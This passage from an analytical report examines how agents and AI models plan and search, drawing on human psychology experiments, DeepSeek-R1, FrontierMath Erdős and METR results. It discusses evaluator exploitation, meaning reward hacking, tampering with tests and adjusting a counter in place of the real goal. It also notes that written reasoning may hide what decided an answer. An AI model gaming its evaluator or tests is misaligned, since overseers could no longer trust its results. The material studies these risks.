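4. Treat whatever is still unsolved as a smaller problem and apply the same method to it.

Someone planning a trip to the grocery store might start by checking only their calendar. If their one free hour is on Thursday, they can rule out nearly every plan without examining any of them. They can then pick the store closest to where they will be and work out the route later.

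The search algorithm A* applies the same idea to routes. Suppose the diamond agent has to truck a press from a port to its workshop. If it ignores the roads, the shortest route from any point is a straight line. A coast road runs 40 km from the port to a town that is 100 km from the workshop in a straight line, so any route through the town must be at least 140 km long. A mountain road runs 30 km from the port to a village that is 130 km from the workshop in a straight line, so any route through the village must be at least 160 km long.

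A* explores the roads beyond the town first. If it finds a complete route of 155 km, it can stop without exploring any road beyond the village, because none of them could lead to a shorter route. If a flood has closed a bridge and the detour makes the coast route 170 km, it has to go back and explore the mountain route. It can also solve a smaller problem the same way, such as getting the truck from the town to the other side of the river.

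Wentworth observes that a heuristic like this depends much more on the environment than on the goal. Straight-line distance is a useful guide to almost any destination by road, but it doesn't help with moderating an online debate. An agent could therefore learn heuristics while pursuing familiar goals and apply them to a new one. It could also store solutions to subproblems that recur, such as raising money. This is probably the best explanation of how a planner could solve a novel problem without an enormous search, as long as the environment is fairly familiar.

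Vendrov accepted much of this description but called the human kind of reasoning "not very search-like". He noted that A* typically evaluates millions of candidates on realistic problems, whereas people evaluate perhaps a few dozen and otherwise rely on abstractions and analogies. Another reader asked what finds the solution to each simplified problem, since a map application that shows only open stores still has to go through a list of stores. Wentworth replied that listing candidates is fine once a problem has only a few dimensions left, and that most of the work is in reducing it to that point.

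### Where the evaluation goes

The agent with the truck still evaluates when it compares 140 with 160 and explores the coast road because of the result. So subgoals and heuristics replace one judgment about complete plans with many small judgments about parts of plans. This counts as search over evaluated plans as defined here, and how dangerous it is depends on whether the agent is harder to fool when it judges parts than when it judges complete plans.

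Plans for subgoals are probably easier to evaluate than plans for the whole problem. Turner argues that open-ended problems are harder to evaluate because more can happen, and because the number of plans grows exponentially with their length. By the same reasoning, a three-step plan for sealing a press should be easier to judge than a year-long plan for making diamonds. The agent can also test short plans, since it can find out within a day whether a seal holds.

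A* is also protected by the way it uses its heuristic. The straight-line estimate is nearly always too short and never too long, so unfinished routes look better than they are. This never makes A* choose a bad route, because it adds up the real road lengths before accepting one. The error only wastes time on roads that turn out to be longer than they looked. An agent could handle quartz in the same way. A crude test of hardness and clarity can do little harm if the agent uses it only to choose which methods to examine next, and uses a jeweler's test to choose which one to adopt.

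But scoring fewer candidates doesn't necessarily put less pressure on the evaluator. Suppose a 12-step plan has four parts with 1,000 options each, any option for one part can go with any option for the others, and the plan's score is the sum of the parts' scores. An agent that picks the best option for each part scores only 4,000 pieces, but it ends up with the same plan it would have chosen by scoring all 10^12 combinations.

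In the bell-curve model from the discussion of the optimizer's curse, the average plan made 400 diamonds. Suppose each of the four parts accounts for a quarter of the variation in both value and error. An agent that picks the best of 1,000 options for each part then makes about 858 diamonds but expects 1,316. With the same effort, it could instead score 4,000 complete plans, but it would then make about 656 diamonds and expect 912. Splitting the problem therefore increases both the number of diamonds the agent makes and the error in its forecast. This means Turner's side can't cite a small number of scored candidates as proof that an agent is barely optimizing.

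Splitting the task does change which exploits the agent can find. If one part is "obtain stones", the agent will choose quartz for that part as surely as it would in a search over complete plans. But it would probably miss an exploit that depends on a particular combination of early and late steps, because it never scores those steps together. For the same reason, it can fail to notice that a combination is harmful. Borrowing against the workshop may look fine as a way to raise money, and selling the workshop may look fine as a way to pay for a press, but an agent that does both is in serious trouble because it has sold the collateral for its loan.

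A subgoal can also become a flawed measure of success. If the agent adopts "own 500 clear stones by June" as a subgoal, even a perfect evaluator of progress toward it will count quartz as progress. The mistake is then in the choice of subgoals, and somebody has to evaluate that choice too.

### How far ahead people look

Human planners are useful evidence because they solve long, new problems, and psychologists can vary a task to see which possibilities people consider. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) asked 46 volunteers to move between six boxes on a screen by pressing one of two keys. Each move won or lost a certain amount, and volunteers tried to earn as much as possible in two to eight moves. Eight moves allow 256 sequences. On half the trials, volunteers had to enter the whole sequence before seeing any move carried out.

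A few moves caused a large loss of 140, 100 or 70, depending on the group. The volunteers tended to stop thinking about a sequence as soon as it reached one of these losses. This was harmless in the group that could lose 140, because an equally good sequence always avoided the loss. In the other groups, a gain of 140 could come right after the loss, so ignoring those sequences cost the volunteers money, but they ignored them just as much as the first group did.

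Huys and colleagues compared several models of these choices. A model that evaluated every sequence to the end correctly predicted 77% of the choices, while the best model predicted 91%. The best model assumed that people often stopped evaluating a sequence early, especially after a large loss, and that they were drawn to boxes that had usually paid well. It remained the best after a penalty for its extra complexity. Giving losses more weight than equal gains couldn't explain the results by itself.

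This pruning saves a lot of work, since rejecting a sequence at its first move removes half of the remaining possibilities. But it's a poor habit for long projects, many of which begin with a large loss. Developing a new press, for example, means spending a year's money before making any diamonds. The volunteers did sometimes accept an early loss when there were few moves to consider.

The experiment also showed a local evaluation going wrong. Moving to one of the boxes lost volunteers 20 but usually allowed a large gain on the next move. When they had only one move left, going there just lost them 20, while the other key would have won them 20. They still went there about 40% of the time. The box's good record influenced them even when it was plainly irrelevant.

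People can adjust how far ahead they plan. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025), participants collected gems in puzzles that required looking between one and eight steps ahead. At each difficulty level, their initial plans best matched those of a simulated planner that looked exactly as far ahead as the puzzle required. In *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources* (2015), people chose between two options at each step, so each further step of look-ahead doubled the number of paths. The strategies that best described their choices looked further ahead only if they recalculated less often. This trade-off would be expected if people searched but could do only a limited number of calculations per step.

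In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden and colleagues found that people look further ahead as they get better at a version of four-in-a-row played on a 36-square board. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* (2023) notes that the kind of model these researchers use describes human moves well both in the laboratory and online. There are about 45 million possible sequences of five moves from an empty board, so a skilled player who looks five moves ahead must be ignoring almost all of them.

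The psychologist Gary Klein interviewed experienced fire commanders and concluded that they rarely compared options. A commander would recognize the type of fire, think of one response and imagine carrying it out. If it worked in imagination, the commander went ahead. If not, the commander changed the plan or thought of another. In these accounts, the commander evaluates a plan but only searches, in the sense used here, when the plan fails that check. However, the accounts depend on commanders' memories of fast decisions, and most of the fires resembled earlier ones.

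Chess players appear to combine search with stored patterns. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* (2025) describes them as generating candidate moves, imagining the replies, evaluating the resulting positions and then choosing. It also describes a theory that expertise consists largely of stored patterns of pieces linked to typical moves. If so, practice improves the moves players think of as well as their search.

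### What people do in games they have never played

Most of these tasks gave people time to practice. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what people do without practice. They made 121 board games, nearly all new to the more than 1,000 participants. Players took turns placing pieces on a grid, as in tic-tac-toe, but the rules varied. In some games, getting three in a row meant losing.

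The researchers compared people with a model called the Intuitive Gamer. The model looks only one step ahead when choosing a move. It scores each possible move by how much it would help the player complete a line and how much it would block the opponent, then picks one at random, with higher-scoring moves more likely to be picked. It estimates whether a game is fair by simulating a few complete games played this way.

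When 238 people judged the fairness of games they had only read about, this model explained 81% of the variation in their average judgments, about as much as any model could given the noise in the data. A model that searched about five moves ahead with a more refined evaluator explained 65%, and one that moved at random explained 47%. The spread of people's answers suggested that each person imagined only about five to seven games.

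Another 302 people played 40 of the new games, plus tic-tac-toe, against one another. The one-step model was the best single explanation of their moves in 37 of the 41 games. It did worst on unusual games, such as those where completing a line loses. Models that looked further ahead did about as well as the one-step model late in a game, when few squares were left.

This result complicates the view, which Millidge took from cognitive science, that people act from habit on familiar tasks and plan deliberately on new ones. Here people searched a new game less deeply than experts search a familiar one, probably because they didn't yet know which possibilities were worth pursuing. Their estimates were reasonable but far from perfect. In the 78 games for which the researchers could work out the result of perfect play, that result explained 62% of the variation in people's estimates.

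The study by Collins and colleagues is weak evidence that people can solve hard new problems with one-step look-ahead. They stress that their games are new examples of a familiar type, and that they don't know how shallow people's reasoning would be in a completely unfamiliar game. Players also didn't have to win, and a first-time player who plays badly can try again, unlike an agent with only one chance to build a press.

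### What people leave out

The number of plans also depends on how much of the world the planner considers. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, argue that people first form a simplified version of a task and then plan within it. They tested this by having people navigate around obstacles in mazes. *How do people see simplify and solve problems*, a summary on the website TheScienceBreaker, explains that a good simplification has to be simple and still lead to a successful plan.

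Choosing a simplification raises the same difficulty as choosing subgoals. A maze with ten obstacles has 1,024 possible simplifications, since the planner can keep or ignore each obstacle. Planning a route in each one to see which works best would take far more effort than planning once with every obstacle included.

Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose a way to avoid this. In their model, a person starts to imagine what will happen, looks where the imagined action is heading, and adds an object to the simulation only when it seems likely to matter. The model doesn't have to compare complete simplifications, because the simulation determines where to look next. It never considers most of the objects but still makes useful predictions.

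Attention also seems to influence which details people include. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (2026), people solved mazes faster when the layout was lateralized, or weighted toward one side, which the original theory didn't predict. They were also faster on trials where their simplified version of the maze differed from the one that was best according to the theory. The researchers suggest that other features of the mazes affected both what people noticed and how fast they were. So people do simplify, but at least partly because of visual attention rather than because they have worked out which details matter.

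A simplification reduces the search by removing details, some of which might be needed to evaluate plans. If the diamond agent's world model includes customers' money but omits their density tests, the agent will rate selling quartz highly. Scoring plans more carefully won't reveal the mistake, because the error is in the world model and was introduced by the same simplification that made planning manageable.

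### Subgoals and habits in human planning

To learn which subgoals people use, Correa and colleagues had 806 people travel around networks of eight connected places. Each person made 30 longer trips interspersed with very short ones, then answered questions such as which place they would visit on the way from A to B. The team used 30 networks and chose many without an obvious bottleneck, because most theories agree about bottlenecks.

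The theory that subgoals reduce the effort of planning fitted people's choices better than competing theories of what subgoals are for. The simple rule of picking places that lie on many shortest routes fitted best. People who chose subgoals more often also took somewhat shorter routes (a correlation of −0.29 with route length), though this doesn't show that the subgoals caused the improvement. The participants had already practiced on each network, so the experiment doesn't show how people would divide up a project that nobody has attempted.

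People can choose goals by habit, as well as actions. Cushman and Morris (2015), in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, describe a planner that picks goals by habit, based on how rewarding they have been, and then works out how to reach them. In their experiments, people did this spontaneously. Selecting a goal by habit takes almost no effort, and planning how to reach it lets the person adapt to new circumstances. Morris, Phillips and Cushman (2016) report in *Habits of thought generate candidate actions for choice* that options that have usually been good also tend to come to mind first, even when they don't suit the task.

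This arrangement saves effort on choosing the goal, where an error would do the most harm. An agent that picks "raise more money" out of habit may plan very competently toward it when it should have been fixing the press. The planner would not detect this mistake because it evaluates only the routes to the chosen goal.

### Three plans at a time

Turner remarked that he usually considers at most three plans. This seems hard to reconcile with Byrnes's view that optimizing an evaluator's output is "more-or-less how human brains choose plans". Byrnes also doubted that anyone could build a generally intelligent AI that worked differently.

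The experiments make Turner's number plausible if it refers to complete plans that a person consciously considers. People imagined a few games before judging a new one, stopped following sequences that looked bad, and left most objects out of their thinking. None of this resembles choosing the highest-scoring plan from all possible plans, and Huys and colleagues' volunteers repeatedly missed the best sequence because they had stopped looking.

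But his number probably undercounts the options the brain scores. The Intuitive Gamer may score 100 possible moves on an empty ten-by-ten board before it makes one, and a person who played that way might say they had considered two or three. In the studies of moves and games, the models that matched people best all predicted some consequences, gave them values and let the values influence the choice. That supports Byrnes's view that human planning involves an evaluator. But these models describe behavior, so they can't establish that the brain does the same calculations.

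We can't tell from these experiments whether people ever aim at the evaluator's output, because every task had a clear goal, and wanting to win the game led to the same moves as wanting a high internal score. The sessions were also short, lasting an hour and a half for Huys and colleagues and about 17 minutes for Correa and colleagues. The dispute is about planning a year ahead with an evaluator that might be badly wrong, and no participant had to do that.

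### Ideologies and the search a whole society does

Wei Dai objected that people, who have values and consider only a few plans at a time, still talk themselves into dangerous ideologies. One of his examples was Heaven's Gate, an American religious group. In 1997, 39 of its members killed themselves because they believed a spacecraft would collect them.

A rough calculation shows why he looks at societies. Suppose each person weighs 30 plans or ideas a day, and one in a billion is both harmful and convincing. One person would come across such an idea about once in 91,000 years, but a city of a million people would produce about eleven every year. Those eleven can then spread, so most people who believe a harmful idea didn't have to think of it themselves.

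Wei Dai suggested that if an AI had to search as much as a society to match its abilities, the AI could be even worse off than the society. Harmful ideas may be more common in unexplored areas, and the AI would probably have to search further to find the better-than-human plans people will want from it. On this argument, a great deal of ordinary thinking is enough to put an AI in danger, even if it doesn't aim for high scores or search the whole plan space.

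If Turner is right that people design most such ideas to win converts, an agent thinking on its own would face much less of this pressure. He also asked how large the risk was, but neither he nor Wei Dai gave a figure.

Wei Dai also gave the example of people who fund effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. They read many proposals, some presumably written to exploit their judgment. Nobody calls this hopeless, and the funders try to make their evaluations harder to fool. Turner agreed that this is sensible in a world that already contains people seeking status and power, but he said that anyone designing a charitable system from scratch should not fill it with agents whose aim is to impress the funders.

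Turner's answer is strong for deliberate fraud but weaker for ideas that nobody designed. He remarked that major religions presumably evolved to spread without anyone choosing this. If the ideas people find most convincing survive, a society selects for ideas that fool its members' judgment, even if every member is sincere. Many copies of an AI that share their conclusions could do the same. A single AI that keeps its conclusions to itself would avoid this, though it would still learn from text written by people trying to persuade one another.

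Societies also catch many of their mistakes. Most people who hear about a dangerous new belief reject it, often because someone else has criticized it. An AI's ideas could be checked in a similar way, but only if the checkers didn't share its errors. Wei Dai would prefer to understand correct reasoning well enough that people and AI systems could safely consider any plan, or at least know which kinds are dangerous to think about. He didn't claim to know how to reach that understanding.

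Wei Dai's argument concerns agents of the kind Turner recommends, so it doesn't weaken Turner's case against grader-optimizers and exhaustive search. How much it should worry the designers of such agents depends partly on what share of harmful ideas comes from people working against their victims. Even if that share is nine in ten, removing those people would lower the rate of harmful ideas only tenfold, so an AI that searched ten times as much as a society would still meet as many of them as the society does now.

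## How current AI systems solve new, long problems

In the early 1930s the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how small the largest of n whole numbers can be if no two subsets of them have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. In 2026 GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, disproved this by showing that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2^n when n is large enough. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the model's cheaper successful attempt took 27 hours and cost $405.

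Nobody had a stored solution to this problem, and solving it took many interdependent steps. The model reasoned at length in writing, the researchers could run it again if it failed, and a separate program checked its proof. Reasoning, rerunning and checking can each involve search over evaluated plans, but a different part of the system selects among the plans in each case.

### Reasoning in writing

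DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how a Chinese company trained a model to write out its reasoning before answering. An early version, R1-Zero, produced 16 answers to each mathematics or programming question, and a program checked whether each was correct. Training then made an answer more or less likely according to

(its score − the average score of the 16) / (the standard deviation of the 16 scores)

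If four answers are right and score 1, and the others score 0, each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

The model learned to check its work and go back to earlier steps, though nobody rewarded it for doing either. During training, its answers grew longer, and its success rate on AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Such a model is searching, in the sense used here, when it tries a substitution, rejects it as unhelpful and tries another, because it uses its evaluation of the first candidate to decide whether to keep it. If it checks its only solution and accepts it, it has evaluated a plan without searching, like Klein's fire commanders.

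The finished model, R1, wrote more when problems were harder. On competition problems from 2024, it used fewer than 7,000 tokens for simple ones and more than 18,000 for the hardest. It solved 61.8% of all the problems, using 8,793 tokens on average. GPT-4o, which usually answers without long reasoning, solved 24.7% and used 711 tokens. Taking GPT-4o's most common answer out of 16 used about 11,000 tokens per problem but hardly helped. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the gap to R1's ability to return to a mistake and fix it, whereas separate answers can't build on one another. That seems plausible, but the two models also had different training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of backtracking.

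Like Leela's further training, this method works poorly for solutions the model rarely produces. If one answer in a thousand is right, all 16 answers are wrong 98% of the time, and the model then learns nothing about which answers are correct.

### Making many attempts

A single answer from R1 was right 79.8% of the time on the 2024 AIME. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 86.7%. A perfect evaluator choosing among the 64 would have scored 90.0%, because at least one of them was right that often. Majority voting therefore achieved about two thirds of the gain possible from choosing among the answers.

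The Erdős problems are a harder test. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68, all unsolved in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them for their importance and difficulty. Five models each made one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two, and the other four solved none.

The researchers also ran Astra on the problems again, often with more money and with changes to the surrounding software. Across all attempts it solved five:

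| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 (the sums problem) | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. The fixed-budget run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solved problem. The comparison is imprecise because OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices and the software undercounted spending. Failed attempts in the fixed-budget run actually used about $550 each. One attempt in that run solved problem 1 for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score because it exceeded the limit.

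Four independent attempts raise a 90% chance of success to nearly 100%, a 30% chance to 76%, and a 0.1% chance to only 0.4%. So removing repeated attempts lowers the success rate most on moderately hard problems. As problems become more novel, the loss grows up to a point and then almost disappears, unless the system can make vastly more attempts.

The table fits this. Repetition mattered for problems 1, 548 and 571, but it wasn't needed for 74 or 126 and didn't help with the other 56. If attempts on those 56 had succeeded even 2% of the time on average, the chance of all 172 failing would have been only about 3%. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* found something similar with an older model, GPT-5, on another set of mathematics problems. Its results from 32 runs ruled out the possibility that GPT-5 could solve many more problems with 100 more attempts.

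Astra sometimes solved the same problem in different ways. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom counted three distinct arguments among its six disproofs of problem 74, and three among its four proofs of problem 126. This suggests that its generator was fairly likely to produce any of several workable approaches, which is a different advantage from being able to score many unlikely ones.

Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29, 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. In September, Epoch AI complained that AI companies disclose little about the experiments behind their mathematical results. Without the number of failed attempts, readers can't tell from a list of solved problems how much selection it took to solve them.

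### Evaluators outside the model

Astra had to write its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The checking program, Comparator, also rejects proofs that cheat by declaring the conjecture to be an axiom, proving a different statement that looks similar, or redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial.

With an evaluator this reliable, more attempts cost money but add very little risk of choosing a false proof. The weakest point is probably translating the problem into Lean, since a model could correctly prove a statement that isn't quite what Erdős asked. An AI system translated 18 of the 68 conjectures, and Bloom reviewed each of those translations.

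Even in mathematics, other evaluators are easier to exploit. Adamczewski and Bloom describe HorizonMath, a benchmark that accepts a proposed formula if its value matches a known number to high precision. A system could pass by writing out the number's digits instead of finding a formula. HorizonMath therefore uses a language model to reject such answers, but this second evaluator could have its own flaws.

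Google DeepMind built two systems that search for solutions and use external checks to test them. AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean, and it solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses language models to suggest changes to a computer program, runs each new version, and builds on those that score well. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 complex matrices using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied recursively.

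In AlphaEvolve, a language model generates suggestions, and the surrounding program tests them and keeps or discards them. R1 does both in its written reasoning. A designer can therefore replace a faulty test in AlphaEvolve immediately, but has to retrain R1 to correct its faulty judgments, though an outside check may catch the resulting mistakes.

DeepSeek also tried combining a language model with tree search, as AlphaGo Zero had done with a Go network. The researchers split answers into parts and trained a value model to score unfinished answers. Text can continue in far more ways than a chess position, so they limited the number of continuations at each point, but the model could then get stuck on mediocre answers. The value model was also hard to train well. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that tree search can help a model answer questions if a good value model already exists, but that getting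 the model to improve repeatedly through its own searches remains a major challenge.

Despite this failure, tree search can help train language models. *DeepSearch* (2025) built it into the training of a much smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights. The model averaged 62.95% on mathematics tests, a record for its size. Prolonged training had needed 5.7 times as much computing time.

DeepSeek's experience with learned evaluators is more useful to Turner's critics. The company avoided these evaluators when training R1 on reasoning problems because it had found that large-scale training leads models to exploit the evaluators' errors. It had the same problem with a model that scored individual reasoning steps. Programs that checked final answers worked better, but they could only be used on questions whose answers a program can check.

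Tasks without such a check still seem to give AI systems more trouble. In November 2026 METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes another outlet's coverage, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Someone developing a new diamond press faces both kinds of task, because a jeweler can check the finished stones but there is no such check for deciding which design to pursue first.

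### How long the tasks are

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It runs each AI agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating human time to the agent's chance of success. The agent's *50% time horizon* is the human time at which that chance is one half. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which the agent usually finishes faster.

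The typical long task in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* resembles debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault. The paper doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. Its sense of "long" is close to what this report means by "long-horizon", although such a task may not be very new.

Longer horizons don't necessarily mean more search. An agent that halves its chance of ruining a task at each step roughly doubles its horizon, whether it makes half as many mistakes or repairs half of them. An earlier METR paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributed the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. An agent may compare several repairs before choosing one, but if it recognizes the fault, it can fix it without comparing any.

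A single time horizon also doesn't show how much a model's success varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts could help only with the tasks where its results were mixed.

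Since May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR has warned that its existing tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

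METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, and agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data published by OpenAI and Google, that time horizons on the companies' own research tasks are far shorter than METR's chart suggests. There is therefore good evidence that AI agents can handle many well-specified software tasks lasting hours, but much weaker evidence that they can handle a year of research with changing goals.

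### Without the written reasoning

If long problems require search, and models search mostly in writing, then stopping them from writing should hurt most on long problems. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra on tasks it had to answer immediately, without written reasoning (also called "chain of thought", or CoT). It estimated Astra's 50% horizon at 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about three minutes for the earlier GPT-5.5.

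The figure for Astra is a rough guess. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 sets of tasks, which left too few hard sets to fit a sensible curve. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets, with tasks lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. Without this assumption, the best-fitting horizon was two and a half hours, with no upper limit. One commenter doubted the assumption and thought Astra might well solve 60% of real tasks lasting two to four hours. The difference between Astra's horizon and METR's wouldn't measure what written reasoning adds, because METR used different tasks.

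The scores on separate tasks are more informative. Without writing anything down, Astra scored 100% on a test of causal reasoning and 78% on chess puzzles, but only 31% on sudoku and 15% on KenKen, another number puzzle. People often solve number puzzles by trying a number and removing it if it causes a contradiction, so these results fit the idea that some problems require search. But Astra also scored only 20% on hashing, which requires following a fixed calculation with no alternatives to compare. It may have been unable to carry out enough steps of any kind, including those used in search.

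None of these experiments removes backtracking or self-checking alone. Stopping all written reasoning removes both, along with ordinary step-by-step calculation, so it can't show which of them matters most or whether the need for search in particular grows with problem length.

They do show that a model's text can be a poor guide to its computation. In another test, the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each question. This raised Astra's score on competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%, although the numbers contained no reasoning about the problem. The extra tokens presumably let the network do more computation. A model could use that computation to compare several approaches and then write about only one. It could also settle on an answer early and then write out alternatives it was never going to choose. Counting the options in a transcript therefore doesn't measure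 search breadth, and finding out what decided the answer would require interventions like those on the Sokoban network.

### Turner's prediction from 2023

Soares claimed that it would be close to a contradiction for AI systems to succeed at long tasks without having more wants, in his behaviorist sense. Turner replied that he expected AI systems to manage such tasks, for example writing books with foreshadowing, without any general goal-directedness that carried over from one situation to another.

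He gave a 70% chance that by December 2025, AI systems could write novels that would win at least half of blind comparisons with a random novel from an American bookstore. He was 85% confident that, if so, systems about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Together these imply about a 60% chance that systems this tool-like could write such novels by then. He also expected most of the agency in such systems to come from surrounding programs that prompt a model to plan, criticize its plan, carry it out and review the result.

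A commenter objected that almost the whole disagreement was about what "tool-like" means. Another suggested that a tool has no preferences about the outside world that hold regardless of its instructions. Turner thought a bet needed only judges, perhaps AI researchers answering a poll. Blind comparisons of novels could settle whether the systems write well enough, but those judges would still have to decide whether the systems are tool-like.

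Astra's work on the Erdős problems fits Turner's main prediction but is limited evidence for it. Astra took 41 hours to prove the conjecture in problem 571, a goal that came from its instructions. But it worked in an isolated computer environment with one assignment and very little opportunity to pursue anything else, so an agent with strong goals of its own might have produced the same proof.

His expectation about surrounding programs looks weaker. R1 learned to check and revise its reasoning through training, without a program telling it when to do so. On a different collection of open conjectures, agents with helpers and an archive of mathematics papers were as successful as a basic agent with few tools. Those agents still ran inside a program that kept calling the model, but much of the ability to plan and correct mistakes seems to be in the model.

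Better evidence for Turner would be a model that works on long projects with very different goals, drops each goal when told to, and shows no common aim across them. Evidence against him would be a model that pursues the same unrequested outcome in mathematics, programming and business, even when this makes it worse at its assigned work.

High test scores could be such an outcome. METR checks its agents' runs for reward hacking and has people review the suspicious ones. If a model tampered with tests in every kind of work, including kinds it had never trained on, and despite clear instructions not to, it would look a lot like a grader-optimizer. Tampering only with programming tests like those from its training would instead fit Turner's account of shards.

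## Whether values can shape which plans are thought of

On Turner's account, an agent's values have much of their effect before it has a complete plan to score, by shaping which plans it thinks of. An honest shopkeeper who runs short of money might think of holding a sale, asking for a loan or finding a cheaper supplier. She doesn't list ways to rob her customers and then reject each one. If a capable AI system could plan like this, it would never think of most harmful plans or most plans that fool its evaluator. The evaluator could then have serious flaws without causing much trouble.

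This claims more than that the agent considers few plans, because the safety has to come from what the values do to the generator.

### How value-child thinks of leaving

Turner's story about value-child, the boy who walks away from his friends so that he won't daydream in math class, is mainly about where that plan came from. It goes roughly like this:

1. His new value, working hard, is active because he is at school. It leads his planning machinery to produce a goal, which is to pay close attention in math.
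2. His prediction that he will daydream conflicts with the goal, so he queries his world model for the reason. The main cause it returns is his friends' conversation about Fortnite.
3. The prediction also rested on an old assumption that he pays only token attention in math. That no longer fits a boy who cares about working hard, so the model recalculates. He now expects to try, but still to be distracted.
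4. His values count against staying, and he adopts the subgoal of removing the cause. The first concrete version of it is to get away from his friends.

Most of this happens unconsciously. He notices only that he is uncomfortable and wants an excuse to leave.

Value-child evaluates his existing plan to stay but doesn't list alternatives to it, so he resembles Klein's fire commanders more than a chess program.

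The diamond agent could work the same way. If the press produces fewer stones than expected, the agent traces the shortfall to a leaking seal and plans to replace it. The agent doesn't think of buying quartz, because quartz plays no part in explaining the shortfall. But if the agent's value responds to the reading on a stone counter instead of to stones, it can trace a low reading to the counter as well as the seal, so adjusting the counter is a natural plan for it to think of.

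The method therefore depends on the value tracking the right thing and on the world model being right about causes. The boy who asks a friend to perform brain surgery on him has used the method correctly, but he started from the false belief that he daydreams because he hasn't had surgery.

### Nudging a generator toward a goal

The commenter who compared the brain to an image generator had in mind *guided diffusion*. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little at a time until it has made a picture. It learns to do this from real pictures with added noise, so each step moves the image toward something that could be a real picture. To get a picture of a dog, designers can add a classifier, a second network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a dog. Each step then combines the diffusion model's correction with a small change that raises the classifier's estimate.

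If s is the strength of the guidance, the chance of getting a particular picture is roughly proportional to

(its probability under the diffusion model) × (the classifier's estimate)^s

In planning, the classifier's evaluation would affect a plan while it is still being formed. Only one plan is ever being formed, so this is evaluation without search in the sense used here.

How safe this is depends on s. Suppose the diamond agent's generator suggests the press 60% of the time, gas about 40%, and quartz one time in a million. A classifier gives these plans a 50%, 80% and 99.9% chance of producing diamonds, and the last figure is a mistake. The agent would then choose as follows:

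| Guidance strength | Press | Gas | Quartz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 1 in a million |
| 1 | 48% | 52% | 1.6 in a million |
| 10 | 1% | 99% | 23 in a million |
| 100 | almost never | 0.01% | 99.99% |

Gentle guidance gives the agent most of the benefit of the classifier while rarely exposing it to the classifier's errors, but strong guidance leads to the same outcome as argmax. Even gentle guidance resembles an attack on the classifier, because it changes a picture in whatever direction raises the classifier's estimate. The result stays sensible only because the diffusion model also moves the picture toward realism.

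Searching for the image that a face classifier rates highest produces nonsense, and people arguing about AI risk have drawn opposite lessons from this. One side points out that good image generators don't work this way. The other side replies that the failure supports their argument, because it shows what happens when powerful optimization is applied to a model that is reliable only on familiar inputs. They add that a generator limited to familiar inputs has learned only the distribution people gave it.

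For planning, I think the second reply matters more as problems get newer. Image generators can combine familiar things in unfamiliar ways, and a planner with a good sense of plausible plans could probably do the same with presses, pumps and loans. But a generator trained on old presses may treat a plan for a truly new kind as implausible. Raising s would make both that plan and the quartz reachable.

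### Filters and silenced reasons

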